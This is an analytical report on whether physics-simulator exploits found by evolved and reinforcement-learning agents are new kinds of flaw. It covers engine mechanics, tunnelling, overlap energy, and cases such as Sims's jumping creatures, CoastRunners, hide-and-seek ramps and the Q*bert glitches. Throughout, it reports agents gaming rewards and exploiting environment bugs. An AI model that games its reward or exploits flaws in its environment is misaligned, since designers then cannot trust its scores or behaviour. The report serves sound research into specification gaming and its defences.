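# Are the simulator exploits that AI agents find new kinds of flaw or known numerical failures?

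## How physics simulators work and how agents exploit them

A physics simulator is a program that computes how bodies move and collide. Researchers use simulators to train robots and to evolve artificial creatures. Some of the resulting agents reach high scores through a simulator exploit, which is behaviour that relies on something the simulator computes wrongly or fails to forbid. In one case, soft robots evolved very small bodies because an error in the simulator helped small bodies move. The simulator calculated their motion so coarsely that they sank into the ground between calculations, and the push that brought them back out carried them along. The question is whether agents like these have found new kinds of flaw or failures that simulator developers already knew about.

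Whether these exploits are new kinds of flaw affects what to expect from AI systems that attack computers. *When AIs Start Hacking* (Schneier, 2021) predicted that AI would find and exploit vulnerabilities at unprecedented speed, scale and scope. Others go further, supposing that a superhuman attacker would use kinds of attack that nobody has conceived of. The notes for *rich domain*, an entry in the Alignment Forum's wiki on AI safety, cite a circuit that evolved into a radio and urge designers to assume that a smarter-than-human intelligence could exploit "the tiniest loophole". Finding an unrepaired case of a textbook failure is evidence that an agent is thorough, but only a failure that no specialist had described would support the claim that superhuman attackers would use new kinds of attack.

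Most of the first-hand accounts come from two collections. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) contains 32 anecdotes from researchers who use artificial selection to breed programs and virtual creatures, including the soft robots. Its sequel, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), contains 26 anecdotes from machine learning more widely.

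### One cycle of the simulation

A physics engine is the part of a simulator that computes the mechanics. *Survey on Physics Engines, Simulation Frameworks, and Benchmarks for Robot Learning* defines it as software that "approximates real-world physical interactions between objects". The engine stores a state, which is the position and velocity of every body, and repeatedly replaces it with a slightly later one. The simulated time between successive states is the time step, written $h$. If $h$ is a hundredth of a second, a ball moving at five metres per second moves five centimetres from one state to the next, and the engine never computes its positions in between.

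Each step in a simulator of rigid (unbending) bodies typically consists of collision detection, contact resolution and time integration, according to *ComFree-Sim* (Borse, Xie and colleagues, 2026). *On Solving the Dynamics of Constrained Rigid Multi-Body Systems with Kinematic Loops* (2025) describes a similar sequence, with the calculation of forces in the middle, as common to all known engines. When an agent is being trained, the program also reads the agent's action before these stages and computes its reward after them. The *Computation* chapter of the manual for MuJoCo, an engine that many robotics and AI researchers use, describes the sequence in detail.

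The action is usually a list of numbers, one for each motor. For a simple motor, MuJoCo turns the number $u$ into a force $p = au + b_0 + b_1 l + b_2 \dot{l}$, where $l$ is the actuator's length, $\dot{l}$ is the rate at which that length changes, and $a$, $b_0$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are constants that the designer sets. The designer also has to add any limits that a real body would have. In a hide-and-seek game that OpenAI built in MuJoCo, the agents could apply a force to themselves even when they weren't touching the ground, and Dharna and colleagues report that the agents used this to "surf" on top of boxes.

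Next the program adds up the forces. The equation of motion in MuJoCo is

$$M\dot{v} + c = \tau + J^{\top} f$$

where $M$ is the inertia of the bodies, $\dot{v}$ their acceleration, $c$ the forces due to gravity and rotation, and $\tau$ the applied forces, including those of the agent's motors. The last term, $J^{\top} f$, is the force from contacts and other constraints, converted into the coordinates of the joints. Everything except $f$ follows from the present state and the action, so the program can already work out how the bodies would move if they touched nothing.

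To find $f$, the simulator must determine which bodies touch. A quick first pass discards pairs that are far apart, and a slower second pass computes the contact points and the distance between the surfaces, which is negative when they overlap. Using exact surfaces takes a lot of computation, so engines substitute simpler ones. MuJoCo displays a mesh as the user drew it but, for collisions, replaces it with its convex hull, the shape a tight wrapping would give. A cup therefore has no inside unless the user assembles it from several convex pieces. *Affine Body Dynamics* (2022) notes that Bullet, an engine from games and animation, also uses convex stand-ins for collisions.

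Collision detection is also approximate in time, because the simulator checks for overlap only in the states it computes. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) explains that most robotics simulators do not try to predict the exact moment of every impact, because doing so becomes intractable in complex scenes. A fast body can therefore pass through a thin one without overlapping it in any computed state (tunnelling), or already be embedded in it when the collision is detected (interpenetration). *Affine Body Dynamics* reports that interpenetrations in Bullet grew more severe with more bodies or longer time steps.

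The contact solver then looks for forces that stop touching bodies from moving into each other. In the direction perpendicular to the surfaces, Le Lidec and colleagues write the requirement, in its basic form, as

$$0 \le \lambda_N \perp c_N \ge 0$$

where $\lambda_N$ is the contact force and $c_N$ the speed at which the bodies separate. Bodies may push but not pull, they may part but not approach, and at least one of the two quantities must be zero. Friction obeys Coulomb's law, which caps the sideways force at a fixed multiple of $\lambda_N$. Each contact changes the load on its neighbours, so the solver has to treat a pile of boxes as one problem. A standard formulation of that problem with friction is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time.

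Engines get around this by starting from a guess and improving it over a limited number of iterations. Many also relax the contact constraints. MuJoCo makes contacts slightly soft so that the problem is easier to solve, and its developers find that ten iterations of one standard solver are enough for typical robot models, though some models are much harder. Soft contacts let objects overlap slightly, which *CLASH* (2026) describes as inevitable "non-physical penetration". MuJoCo's developers would not call this simply an error, because all real materials deform a little, which makes perfectly rigid contact an approximation too.

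Simulators have to remove unwanted overlap between bodies. A common method, the Baumgarte correction, requires the bodies to separate at a speed proportional to the depth of the overlap. Le Lidec and colleagues give its coefficient as proportional to $1/h$. Corrections of this kind keep small errors from accumulating, but they can also give a body energy it should not have, and this added energy moved the soft robots.

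With the forces settled, the integrator advances the state by one time step. An integrator is the rule that computes the next positions and velocities from the present ones and the forces. The simplest is the explicit Euler method:

$$v_{t+h} = v_t + h\,a_t, \qquad q_{t+h} = q_t + h\,v_t$$

Here $q$ is position and $a$ is acceleration. The rule treats velocity and acceleration as constant throughout the step, although both actually change. MuJoCo omits this method because using the new velocity $v_{t+h}$ in the second formula is "strictly better". Better rules can still give different results. The manual mentions a complicated pendulum whose simulation quickly diverges under two of the engine's integrators, keeps its energy under a third and loses energy under a fourth. Reducing the time step $h$ improves all the integrators but slows the program. The developers call the time step perhaps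 the most important parameter a user can adjust.

Simulators round numbers at every stage because a computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits. Single precision keeps about seven significant decimal digits and double precision about sixteen. The method in *Survey of Rigid Body Simulation with Extended Position Based Dynamics* (2023) needs double precision, so its implementers had to bypass the Unity game engine's mostly single-precision mathematics and write their own. A number can also overflow, meaning it becomes too large for its format. MuJoCo checks for invalid or unacceptably large positions, velocities and accelerations at each step, and resets the simulation if it finds any.

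The last step is to compute the reward, which for a walking robot might be the distance covered. The reward function uses the positions the engine calculates and has no separate record of what a real robot would have done, so an error that moves the body forward is rewarded as if it were walking.

### How search turns an error into a strategy

For most uses, these approximations do little harm. Borse and colleagues point out that early engines such as Bullet served animation and games, where motion had to look plausible. But Le Lidec and colleagues estimate that teaching a robot by trial and error can take billions of calls to the simulator. A fault that appears once in a million steps would appear about a thousand times in a billion.

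An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate designs and copies them with random changes, making the most copies of the designs with the highest score, or fitness. In reinforcement learning, a single agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to increase its total reward. Both methods optimize only the score and contain no description of the physics the designer had in mind, so they favor a gain from a rounding error as much as an equal gain from good technique.

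Evolution can exploit a simulator bug even if the advantage is small, and nothing in the process needs to represent the fact that the bug exists. Suppose that one design in a thousand benefits from a fault and leaves 5 percent more offspring as a result, with everything else equal. The ratio of designs with the benefit to designs without it then grows by a factor of 1.05 in each generation, and they make up half the population after about 142 generations. New mutations that enlarge the error have a further advantage. A soft robot with slightly fewer cells would have drifted slightly further than its parents, and its smallest descendants would have drifted further still. Lehman and colleagues report that the robots eventually had only a few cells, and describe minor flaws in simulated physics as "amplified and exploited by evolution".

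More powerful search makes this worse. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, observe that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss. But a search guided by score can also miss exploits, because it needs some score to follow. Dharna and colleagues describe agents' difficulty with games in which tens of thousands of actions can pass before any significant reward. An exploit that raises the score a little at once, and more with each refinement, is much easier to find this way than one that adds nothing until a long sequence of actions is complete. The recorded cases are probably skewed towards the first kind. Agents built on language models are less limited in this way, because they start with a great deal of human knowledge, including some about how software fails.

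### Simulator errors and reward errors

Many of the best-known examples of agents cheating involve no simulator error. Dharna and colleagues define reward hacking as any effective but unintended way of obtaining reward, and they distinguish two kinds. In the first, the reward signal is flawed, and the agent scores well through behaviour that the scoring rules allow but the designer did not want. In the second, the reward may be reasonable, but the environment is too loosely constrained, and the agent uses glitches or omissions to get around the task. Fixing the first kind requires changing what earns reward, while fixing the second requires repairing the environment.

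The boat-racing game CoastRunners is a clear case of a bad reward. The agent was rewarded with the game's own score, which included points for hitting targets along the course. It found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, on fire and colliding with other boats, scoring about 20 percent above the human average. The game's physics worked as intended. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek, the hiders were correctly rewarded for staying hidden, but a flaw in the physics let them push a ramp through a wall by moving it into a corner at the right angle.

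Dharna and colleagues call the distinction between weaknesses of the environment and flaws in the reward fuzzy. In one of their examples, agents learning to fight battles in StarCraft II discovered that if they ran outside the area where the training software controlled them, the game's built-in AI took over and fought competently for them. The researchers changed the area's boundary, so the case counts as a weakness of the environment. If they had penalised leaving the area instead, the same behaviour would have counted as a flaw in the reward.

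Classifying an exploit by the repair somebody happened to choose is awkward. A firmer test is whether the behaviour would still score well if the simulator were corrected and the scoring left unchanged. Circling the lagoon would, and so would an early trick of the virtual creatures that the computer-graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved in the 1990s. Lehman and colleagues recount that the creatures, selected for speed over the ground, grew tall and fell over. Real towers fall too, so correcting the physics would not remove the trick, even though it looks like an abuse of physics. Pushing a ramp through a wall, by contrast, would stop helping once the wall was solid. The test is less decisive where a rule is missing, as in StarCraft, because someone must first decide what the corrected simulator would have forbidden.

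Krakovna and colleagues count exploiting a bad reward and exploiting a simulator bug as specification gaming. They argue that a simulator bug is a problem because the agent can exploit a false assumption, and that a system managing real traffic might rest on an equally false assumption that the routing software has no security holes. This is a good reason for a designer who wants to know what could go wrong not to rely too heavily on the distinction. The distinction still matters for judging novelty, because we can ask whether specialists had already described the mechanism that lets a ramp go through a wall, but no textbook on numerical methods could have listed in advance a reward's mismatch with what one designer wanted.

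## What it means for a flaw to be new

Whether the soft robots' exploit was new depends on how specifically one describes it. To save computation, their simulator used a rule of thumb that gave bodies with fewer cells longer time steps, which caused the smallest robots to sink into the ground. Lehman and colleagues call this an unanticipated edge case, and for that simulator it was. But simulator developers had long known that bodies can sink into each other when the time step is too long.

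### Instance, failure class and channel

An instance is one flaw in one program, such as the rule that gave small robots long time steps. A failure class is a group of flaws that share a mechanism and that the same defence would prevent. The soft robots' flaw belongs to the class in which bodies overlap because the simulator checks too rarely, and a shorter time step guards against the whole class. A channel is a route by which an agent's actions can affect the outcome, whether or not the designer knew of it. One would expect a robot's shape to affect its speed through its weight and gait. In this simulator, shape also affected speed by changing the accuracy of the physics, which was another channel.

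Almost every exploit is a new instance of a flaw, because nobody can describe a flaw in a program before the program exists. Programmers find new instances every day, so finding one more is weak evidence about the finder's abilities. New classes of failure are much rarer. Channels are harder to judge, because a channel can surprise designers even when all the science behind it is old. The circuit that evolved into a radio used a channel its designers hadn't considered, but physicists had understood radio for about a century. An exploit supports the argument that superhuman attackers would use unheard-of kinds of attack only if it belongs to a class, or uses a channel, that no specialist would have thought to list.

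Computer security has a similar distinction. MITRE, an American non-profit, catalogues the types of flaw that occur in software and hardware. Its *CWE Glossary* uses "weakness" for a type of condition that can lead to trouble, "vulnerability" for an actual exploitable flaw in a component, and "attack pattern" for the common approach to exploiting a weakness.

The third term is useful because a fault can be older than its use. Engine developers saw overlapping bodies as a nuisance that made scenes less realistic, whereas the robots used the overlap to travel. Rowhammer, an attack on computer memory, is likewise a new use of a fault that chip makers already knew about. New uses matter most when specialists left a known fault in place because it seemed harmless, since removing it would have prevented the new use.

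Old faults can also form new combinations. In MITRE's example, the calculation of how much memory to reserve overflows, so the program reserves too little and then writes past the end of the reserved space. This pair is common enough to have its own entry in the catalogue, but an agent might find a pair that nobody had thought of. That would be a discovery, though a defence against either fault would still stop it.

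### Known to whom?

In *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), an essay for the National Humanities Center, the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes two senses of "new". She calls an idea P-creative, for "psychological", if it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it. It is H-creative, for "historical", if nobody else has had it before, so far as we know. Children often have P-creative ideas that "may have been in the textbooks for years".

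An evolved creature's exploit always counts as new in something like the first sense, since evolution starts without any knowledge of simulators, though the comparison is loose because evolution has no mind. Such an exploit is still some evidence of ability, even if the flaw was already known. In *Creativity in a nutshell*, Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl deserves credit although Shakespeare had the idea first, but she would deserve less if an adult had been feeding her the ingredients. By the same reasoning, a blind search that finds a textbook failure deserves more credit than a language model that has read the textbook.

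Agents that rediscover known failures may still find new ones later. Dharna and colleagues quote David Silver of Google DeepMind on AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. During 40 days of training, it found the corner patterns that human players had refined over thousands of years, then dropped some of them for patterns no human had known. Agents that have so far exploited only known failures might be at the earlier of these stages. A record full of old failures would therefore show only that agents haven't needed new ones, not that they couldn't find any.

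For an attacker's victims, what matters is who on the defending side knew. Four answers are possible for a simulator:

- **Numerical analysts**, who study how computed approximations go wrong and publish what they learn.
- **The engine's developers**, who may describe a fault in a manual or simply live with it.
- **The person who built the environment**, usually a researcher working with an engine that somebody else wrote.
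- **Nobody.**

A flaw known to one group can be new to another. While the video game NERO was being developed, its evolving robots learned to wiggle up vertical walls. Lehman and colleagues attribute this to a "little-known bug" in the game's engine, Torque, which implies that someone already knew about it, though the game's team learned of it from the robots' behavior. Karl Sims, by contrast, built his own simulator and warned in print in 1994 that evolving creatures would exploit its errors.

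Most anecdotes record only the surprise of the person who built the environment. Dharna and colleagues write of behaviours that developers "thought were impossible", which is evidence of what those developers believed, but a numerical analyst might have been able to warn them. A defender who has never heard of a fault is equally exposed whether or not a specialist knows about it, but the remedy differs. If a specialist does know, the defender can read about the fault or hire someone who understands it. Otherwise, someone has to do the research first.

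### Two tests

Two tests make it easier to judge whether a particular simulator exploit is a new kind of flaw. Both were devised for this report and do not come from the literature.

The **prior-description test** checks whether someone had described the failure class in print before the agent found the exploit. The **standard-defence test** checks whether a safeguard in general use at the time would have blocked the exploit.

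The tests can give different answers. Specialists may have described a failure without having a practical safeguard against it. Conversely, a very general safeguard can stop an exploit even if nobody has described the error behind it. MuJoCo's automatic reset, for example, stops an exploit that depends on an unacceptably large velocity, whatever error produced that velocity. If specialists had described the failure and a known safeguard would have stopped it, the builder left out a known precaution. An exploit that had not been described and that no known safeguard would have stopped is the best evidence for the unknown-unknowns argument, which holds that a superhuman attacker would use kinds of attack nobody has heard of.

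It is also easier to show that a flaw was described before than to show that it wasn't. One dated document is enough to prove an earlier description, but such a document may exist even if nobody has found it yet, so Boden's "so far as we know" applies here too. The test also ignores what people knew but didn't publish. That matters in this field because, according to Lehman and colleagues, researchers passed on most such stories by word of mouth.

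A sceptic could object that the result of the prior-description test is predetermined, because any flaw looks old if its class is broad enough. Every exploit in the record is a case of a program computing something wrongly, and people have known that this happens since the first programs. By that reasoning, no attack could be new, even one that astonished every expert.

The reply is that a class must be narrow enough to imply a defence. "The program computed something wrongly" tells a programmer nothing about what to change. MITRE faces the same problem and sorts its weaknesses into levels. At the top are "pillars" such as Incorrect Calculation, which leaves open where the mistake is and what it affects. Two levels down are "base" weaknesses, with enough detail "to infer specific methods for detection and prevention". One of these is a program's failure to confine a file name to the folder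 it is supposed to stay in, and anyone who reads that description knows roughly what check to write. A failure class in the present sense is about as specific as a base weakness. (MITRE uses the word "class" for the broader level in between.)

The same requirement also prevents people from drawing classes so narrowly that every flaw looks new. Robots sinking into a floor and boxes sinking into each other belong to the same class if shortening the time step prevents both. But the defence has to act on the mechanism that produces the flaw. Watching a video of every winning agent would catch many exploits, from rounding errors to missing walls, but that wouldn't make them one class, because watching changes nothing in the simulator. Some borderline cases will remain, and people who disagree about them should at least be able to say which defence they have in mind.

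Hindsight can make a new flaw look like a known one, which is a subtler problem than loosely defined classes. Lehman and colleagues warn that people overestimate how predictable an event was once they know that it happened, and they ask readers to make allowances for experimenters who failed to foresee what now looks obvious. Their request is fair, and the same caution applies to anyone who reads an explanation of an exploit and then looks for an old textbook that covers it, because they will usually find one.

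Patent law has the same difficulty, because a court must decide whether an invention would have been obvious before anyone made it. The legal scholar Gregory Mandel (2006) tested this experimentally in *Patently Non-Obvious* and found that hindsight distorted such judgements more than expected, and that warning jurors about it didn't solve the problem. According to the 271 Patent Blog (2006), educating jurors and giving them incentives to avoid hindsight also failed. The only approach that substantially reduced the bias was to consider the earlier inventions and the problem to be solved before looking at the new invention.

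The prior-description test should follow the same order. One first lists the failures that specialists had described by a given date, along with their defences, and then checks whether the exploit falls under any of them. This order also separates predicting a failure from predicting how an agent would trigger it, which are easy to confuse in hindsight. A specialist could have said in advance that long time steps would let bodies sink into the ground, but might not have predicted that robots would shrink themselves to obtain long time steps. The researchers' surprise was therefore reasonable, even though the failure class was old.

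### Two bugs in Q\*bert

In the game Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing the colour of each, while enemies chase them. The most persistent enemy is Coily, a purple spring. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained a neural network with 1.7 million adjustable numbers to play the version for the Atari 2600, a home console. They used a basic evolutionary algorithm from the 1970s. In each round, it made 798 randomly altered copies of the network, had each play a game, and moved the network towards a weighted average of the 50 highest scorers. Each game lasted at most 25,000 decisions.

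The algorithm found two strange ways to score. In one, the agent waits until Coily is right beside it and jumps off the pyramid. Coily follows and dies, the agent collects the points, and the cycle starts again. Chrabaszcz and colleagues at first described this as trading a life for enough points to earn another. Lehman and colleagues, including Chrabaszcz, later explained that a known bug keeps the game from counting the jump as a lost life. A trade that the scoring rules permit involves no fault in the program, so the researchers had to learn more about the game before they could say whether the program had a flaw.

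In the other method, which made the news, the agent completes the first level and then hops about, apparently at random. The game doesn't move on to the second level, the platforms blink, and the score climbs to nearly a million points before time runs out. The previous best by a computer program was around 24,000. The network couldn't do this reliably and got a low score in 22 of 30 evaluation games. Its average was 263,242, about what eight games near 970,000 and 22 poor ones would give. Two other training runs with the same settings averaged only about 16,700 and 5,100.

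Lehman and colleagues call this second bug previously unknown. They add that even the original developers of Q\*bert were unaware of it, but note that those developers had made a different version, which greatly weakens the claim. BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* quotes Warren Davis, who worked on the arcade original, as saying that he wasn't familiar with the converted version's code and doubted that the arcade game would behave the same way. Pixelated Arcade's *Q\*bert* credits Dave Hampton as the programmer of the Atari 2600 version, so Davis's unawareness of the bug doesn't show whether Hampton knew about it.

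Some players say they had already seen the bug. In *Qbert infinite points* (2018), a thread that mckafka99 started on a forum for Atari enthusiasts, one player wrote that it had happened often enough to be recognisable as a bug, but never on demand, and that the character always died before there was any chance to exploit it. In *AI beats Qbert in all new way* (2018), a thread that LS650 started on the same forum, another player remembered seeing it once on a real console. Both wrote after the story had broken, so hindsight may have sharpened their memories. If they are right, the behaviour had occurred before anyone published it. They noticed it without knowing its cause, and they fall outside the three groups of possible knowers because players neither study numerical methods nor write the software.

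The fault is in the game, not in the emulator, the program that imitates the console on a modern computer. Several forum users had suspected the emulator, but by early April 2018 a player had reproduced the trick on a console. According to Atari Compendium's *Q\*BERT*, a list of the game's quirks compiled by enthusiasts, the trick requires the player to pause slightly before the first jump after completing the level.

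The jump-off bug partly meets the prior-description test, because players had described the behaviour but not its mechanism. Atari Compendium credits Tom E. Swingle with a trick in which the player jumps off the top of the pyramid to the right, with Coily close behind, without losing a life. It lists the agent's version separately as a "similar" glitch, because the agent jumps off to the left from a different cube. The two versions count as one instance if the same error in the code causes both, which seems likely. The standard-defence test can't be applied yet, because nobody can say which safeguard was missing until someone finds that error.

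Neither test shows whether the flaw behind the blinking platforms is new. No description of it from before 2018 has been found, but the prior-description test applies to classes of flaw, and a flaw can't be assigned to a class without a diagnosis. Chrabaszcz and colleagues said only that the game failed to advance for a reason unknown to them.

The one proposed diagnosis comes from a user called ChildOfCv, who studied how the game uses memory and posted it in LS650's discussion in July 2020. The program keeps a list of horizontal positions for objects falling down the pyramid, one for each row from the second to the sixth and last. The timer that counts down to the end of the level is stored in the next memory location after the list. A separate bug sometimes makes Coily move two squares at once. If this happens just above the bottom row, Coily lands in a seventh row that doesn't exist, and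 the program stores Coily's position one place past the end of the list, where the timer is. The program keeps overwriting the timer, so it never reaches zero and the level never ends.

If ChildOfCv is right, this is an out-of-bounds write, one of the most familiar failures in programming. The Morris worm, which disrupted much of the early internet in 1988, spread partly through one. The standard defence is to check that a position in a list exists before writing to it, which many programming languages do automatically. The programmer of an early cartridge, with 128 bytes of working memory, had good reason to skip the check, but the answer to both tests would still be yes. The flaw that supposedly escaped everyone for decades would then be an ordinary example of an old class, triggered by a second bug that players had already noticed.

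ChildOfCv called the diagnosis just a theory and hadn't confirmed it by watching the memory while the glitch ran. Until somebody does, "previously unknown" applies at most to this particular glitch, and Q\*bert shouldn't count as evidence for or against new kinds of flaw. Anyone who can trigger the glitch in an emulator that displays memory could easily check, and ChildOfCv's post ends by asking for a saved copy of an affected game.

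## Collision errors

Collision errors are usually easier to diagnose than the Q\*bert glitch, because most of them follow from two ordinary features of physics engines. An engine checks for contact only in the states it computes, so an object can pass through a wall between two of those states. The engine also pushes apart any bodies that overlap in a computed state, which can give them energy that no motor supplied.

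### Passing through a wall

Suppose a ball 0.1 m across flies at 20 m/s towards a wall 0.1 m thick, in a simulator that computes 60 states per second. The ball moves about 0.33 m between states. It overlaps the wall for 0.2 m of its path, which is the wall's thickness plus the ball's diameter. If the computed positions fall at random along the path, the chance that one lies within those 0.2 m is 0.2/0.33, or 60 percent. In the other 40 percent of approaches, the ball is in front of the wall in one state and behind it in the next, and the engine registers no collision.

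For a ball of diameter $D$ moving at speed $v$ towards a wall of thickness $W$, the chance of tunnelling is

$$P = 1 - \frac{W + D}{vh}$$

if the distance per step, $vh$, is greater than $W + D$. Otherwise it is zero. In this example tunnelling begins above 12 m/s. At 13 m/s about 8 percent of balls get through, so a developer who tested the wall with ten random throws would have a 45 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. At 40 m/s the figure is 70 percent.

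A ball can pass through the wall even when the engine registers the collision. If the ball's centre is already past the middle of the wall, an engine that pushes bodies apart by the shortest route will push the ball out on the far side. That would happen in half of the registered collisions, so at 20 m/s about 70 percent of the balls would end up behind the wall.

An agent that controls the throw can do much better than chance. In a deterministic simulator, the same throw always produces the same computed positions, so the release point determines whether the ball gets through. Out of every 0.33 m of possible release points, 0.13 m lead to tunnelling. A thrower whose ball would be stopped can therefore get it through by stepping back 0.2 m or less. At 13 m/s, the range of successful release points is less than 2 cm wide. An agent that repeats its movements exactly can release the ball within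 that range every time, while a person rarely would.

Search can find the right release point too. If agents in a population throw from different places and score when the ball gets past the wall, those standing in the right range score every time and leave the most offspring. After some generations, nearly all of them throw from there, and a fault that affected 40 percent of random throws now affects almost 100 percent. If the starting distance varies between trials, the agent also has to sense its distance from the wall and adjust its position, which is harder to learn but gives the same result. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents needed similar precision in angle to push ramps through walls.

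### Energy from overlap

Many engines treat overlapping surfaces as if they were compressed springs. A spring of stiffness $k$ compressed by a distance $d$ pushes with a force $kd$, and it releases

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}kd^2$$

as it returns to its natural length. With a stiffness of 10,000 N/m and an overlap of 5 cm, that is 12.5 joules, enough to lift a one-kilogram body by about 1.3 m.

A real spring returns only the energy used to compress it, and a real ball slows down as it flattens against the floor. A simulated ball can sink into the floor without slowing down, because the spring applies no force until a computed state shows an overlap. Suppose a one-kilogram ball is just touching the floor and moving down at 3 m/s, again with 60 steps per second. In the next state it is 5 cm deep and still moving at 3 m/s. The spring then pushes up with 500 N for a whole step, which changes the ball's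 velocity by 8.3 m/s, so the ball leaves the floor at 5.3 m/s. Ignoring gravity during that step, its kinetic energy has risen from 4.5 to 14.2 joules. At these speeds, a ball dropped from just under half a metre would bounce to nearly a metre and a half.

The size of the effect depends on the time step. A body moving at speed $v$ can sink by at most $vh$ before the spring acts, so the ratio of the spring's energy to the body's own kinetic energy is at most

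$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}k(vh)^2}{\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2} = \frac{kh^2}{m}$$

where $m$ is the body's mass. In the example this ratio is 2.8, and a time step a tenth as long would reduce it to 0.028. Stiff surfaces, light bodies and long time steps all make overlapping more profitable. Evolving creatures often control their own mass, and some have had control over the time step too.

### What specialists had already published

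Computer animators were discussing these problems before anyone evolved a creature in a physics simulator. Moore and Wilhelms (1988), in *Collision Detection and Response for Computer Animation*, note that animated objects may interpenetrate, and present two algorithms for detecting collisions and two ways of responding to them. One response uses springs. The other calculates the result of a collision between articulated bodies (rigid parts joined together) while conserving momentum. They cite John Boyse's article on interference between solids (1979) and John Canny's memo on collision detection for moving polyhedra (1984).

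The simplest defence is a shorter time step. The ball in the example can't tunnel if the simulator computes at least 100 states per second. But the whole simulation then takes longer, and a faster ball or a thinner wall brings the problem back. *Robust Continuous Collision Detection* (2017) notes that sampling the motion too coarsely misses collisions, while sampling too finely takes a lot of computation.

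Another defence is to go back to the moment of contact. In course notes on physically based animation, Baraff (1997) taught programmers to search for the time when a body first touches the floor, to within a small tolerance, and to advance the simulation only that far before computing the response. A search that halves an interval of a sixtieth of a second ten times locates the contact to within 16 microseconds, during which a ball at 20 m/s moves a third of a millimetre. This removes nearly all of the energy that comes from overlap. It doesn't prevent tunnelling if the search begins only when a computed state shows an overlap, because a ball that jumps the whole wall between states never overlaps it.

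Continuous collision detection prevents tunnelling because it examines the path between states. A ball whose front is a distance $g$ from the wall reaches it after a time $g/v$, so it hits the wall during the current step if $g/v \le h$. Finding the contact time is much harder for rotating bodies with complicated shapes, and the engine may have to do it for many pairs of bodies. Many engines therefore leave continuous detection off by default, so tunnelling can still occur if users don't know they need to turn it on.

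The strongest defences rule out overlap altogether. Incremental Potential Contact, a method that Li and colleagues published in 2020, adds an energy that depends on the distance $d$ between two surfaces:

$$b(d) = -(d - \hat{d})^2 \ln\frac{d}{\hat{d}} \quad \text{for } 0 < d < \hat{d}$$

This energy is zero when the surfaces are further apart than a small threshold $\hat{d}$ and grows without limit as the distance approaches zero. The method also uses continuous collision detection to cut short any trial movement that would make the surfaces cross. Bodies that start apart therefore stay apart, and the engine never has an overlap to correct. *Physical AI*, an October 2026 survey by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, notes that this guarantee depends on the algorithm's assumptions. It adds that the method can't supply the stiffness or friction of a particular sponge,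 which must still be measured.

Incremental Potential Contact was published after the best-known collision exploits, which date from the early 1990s to about 2013. The standard-defence test must therefore use older safeguards: shorter time steps, a search for the moment of contact, damping (a force that opposes motion and removes energy), and collision rules that conserve momentum.

### Sims's jumping creatures

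Karl Sims's creatures consisted of rigid blocks connected by joints, and a simple neural network controlled the forces at each joint. When he selected them for jumping, some evolved to exploit a fault in the code that detected and resolved collisions. Lehman and colleagues report that if a creature knocked the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way, the error threw it impossibly high into the air. Sims patched the fault, and later generations evolved movements that obeyed the laws of physics.

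A creature should not have been able to launch itself by hitting its own body. When two parts of a body collide, they push on each other with equal and opposite forces, so the collision doesn't change the body's total momentum. A creature can leave the ground only by pushing against it. Either Sims's code failed to keep the two forces equal and opposite, or it added energy to the limbs that the creature then used to push off the ground.

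The cause may have been an error in conserving momentum, since a bug of that kind let other Sims creatures move by hitting themselves with paddle-like limbs they had grown. Overlap is also possible, because the simulator used springs for gentle contacts and sudden impulses for fast ones. Taylor and Massey, who rebuilt Sims's system around 2000, describe its contacts in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* as using the penalty method, the usual name for corrective springs.

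Under either explanation, the exploit meets the prior-description test. Moore and Wilhelms published a momentum-conserving collision response for jointed bodies six years before Sims described his creatures, and they discussed interpenetration in the same paper. Sims's warning that evolving creatures would exploit energy leaks is weaker evidence of earlier knowledge, because he probably wrote it after watching them do so. No published account identifies the faulty code, but the verdict would change only if the fault were something more unusual than an unbalanced push or an unwanted overlap.

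The standard-defence test is harder to apply here. A collision response that conserved momentum, or a check that no collision adds energy, would probably have stopped the jumpers. Both were possible with published methods, but probably neither was in general use. Sims had to write his own physics code, and Taylor and Massey describe off-the-shelf engines as a recent convenience at the time of their own work. Sims's simulator, as published, did shorten the time step whenever a new overlap grew too large. If that safeguard was already in place when the jumpers evolved, it failed to stop them, and if he added it afterwards, he may have done so because of them.

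### Soft robots that shed their cells

In *Unshackling Evolution* (2013), Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues evolved robots made of soft cubes, usually in a 10 × 10 × 10 grid. Some cubes swelled and shrank rhythmically like muscle, while others were passive and either soft or stiff. A robot's score was the distance its centre of mass moved during ten cycles of swelling and shrinking. Each experimental condition had 35 separate runs, each with a population of 30 robots for 1,000 generations. That allows for about a million trials per condition, so a fault that only a few designs could trigger had many chances to appear.

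The exploit worked because the simulator's time step depended on the robot's design. According to Lehman and colleagues, the simulator used shorter steps for robots with more cells because it treated them as less stable. Robots that lost cells got longer steps, and the simulator's corrective pushes made them vibrate and drift quickly across the floor.

The simulator's makers describe a different rule. Hiller and Lipson (2014), in *Dynamic Simulation of Soft Multimaterial 3D-Printed Objects*, set the limit

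$$h < \frac{1}{2\pi\omega}, \qquad \omega = \sqrt{\frac{k}{m}}$$

where $\omega$ is the highest natural frequency of any bond between neighbouring cubes, $k$ is the stiffness of that bond and $m$ is the smaller of the two masses it connects. The number of cells doesn't appear in this formula. The version that Cheney and colleagues used may have had another rule, or the anecdote may simplify what happened.

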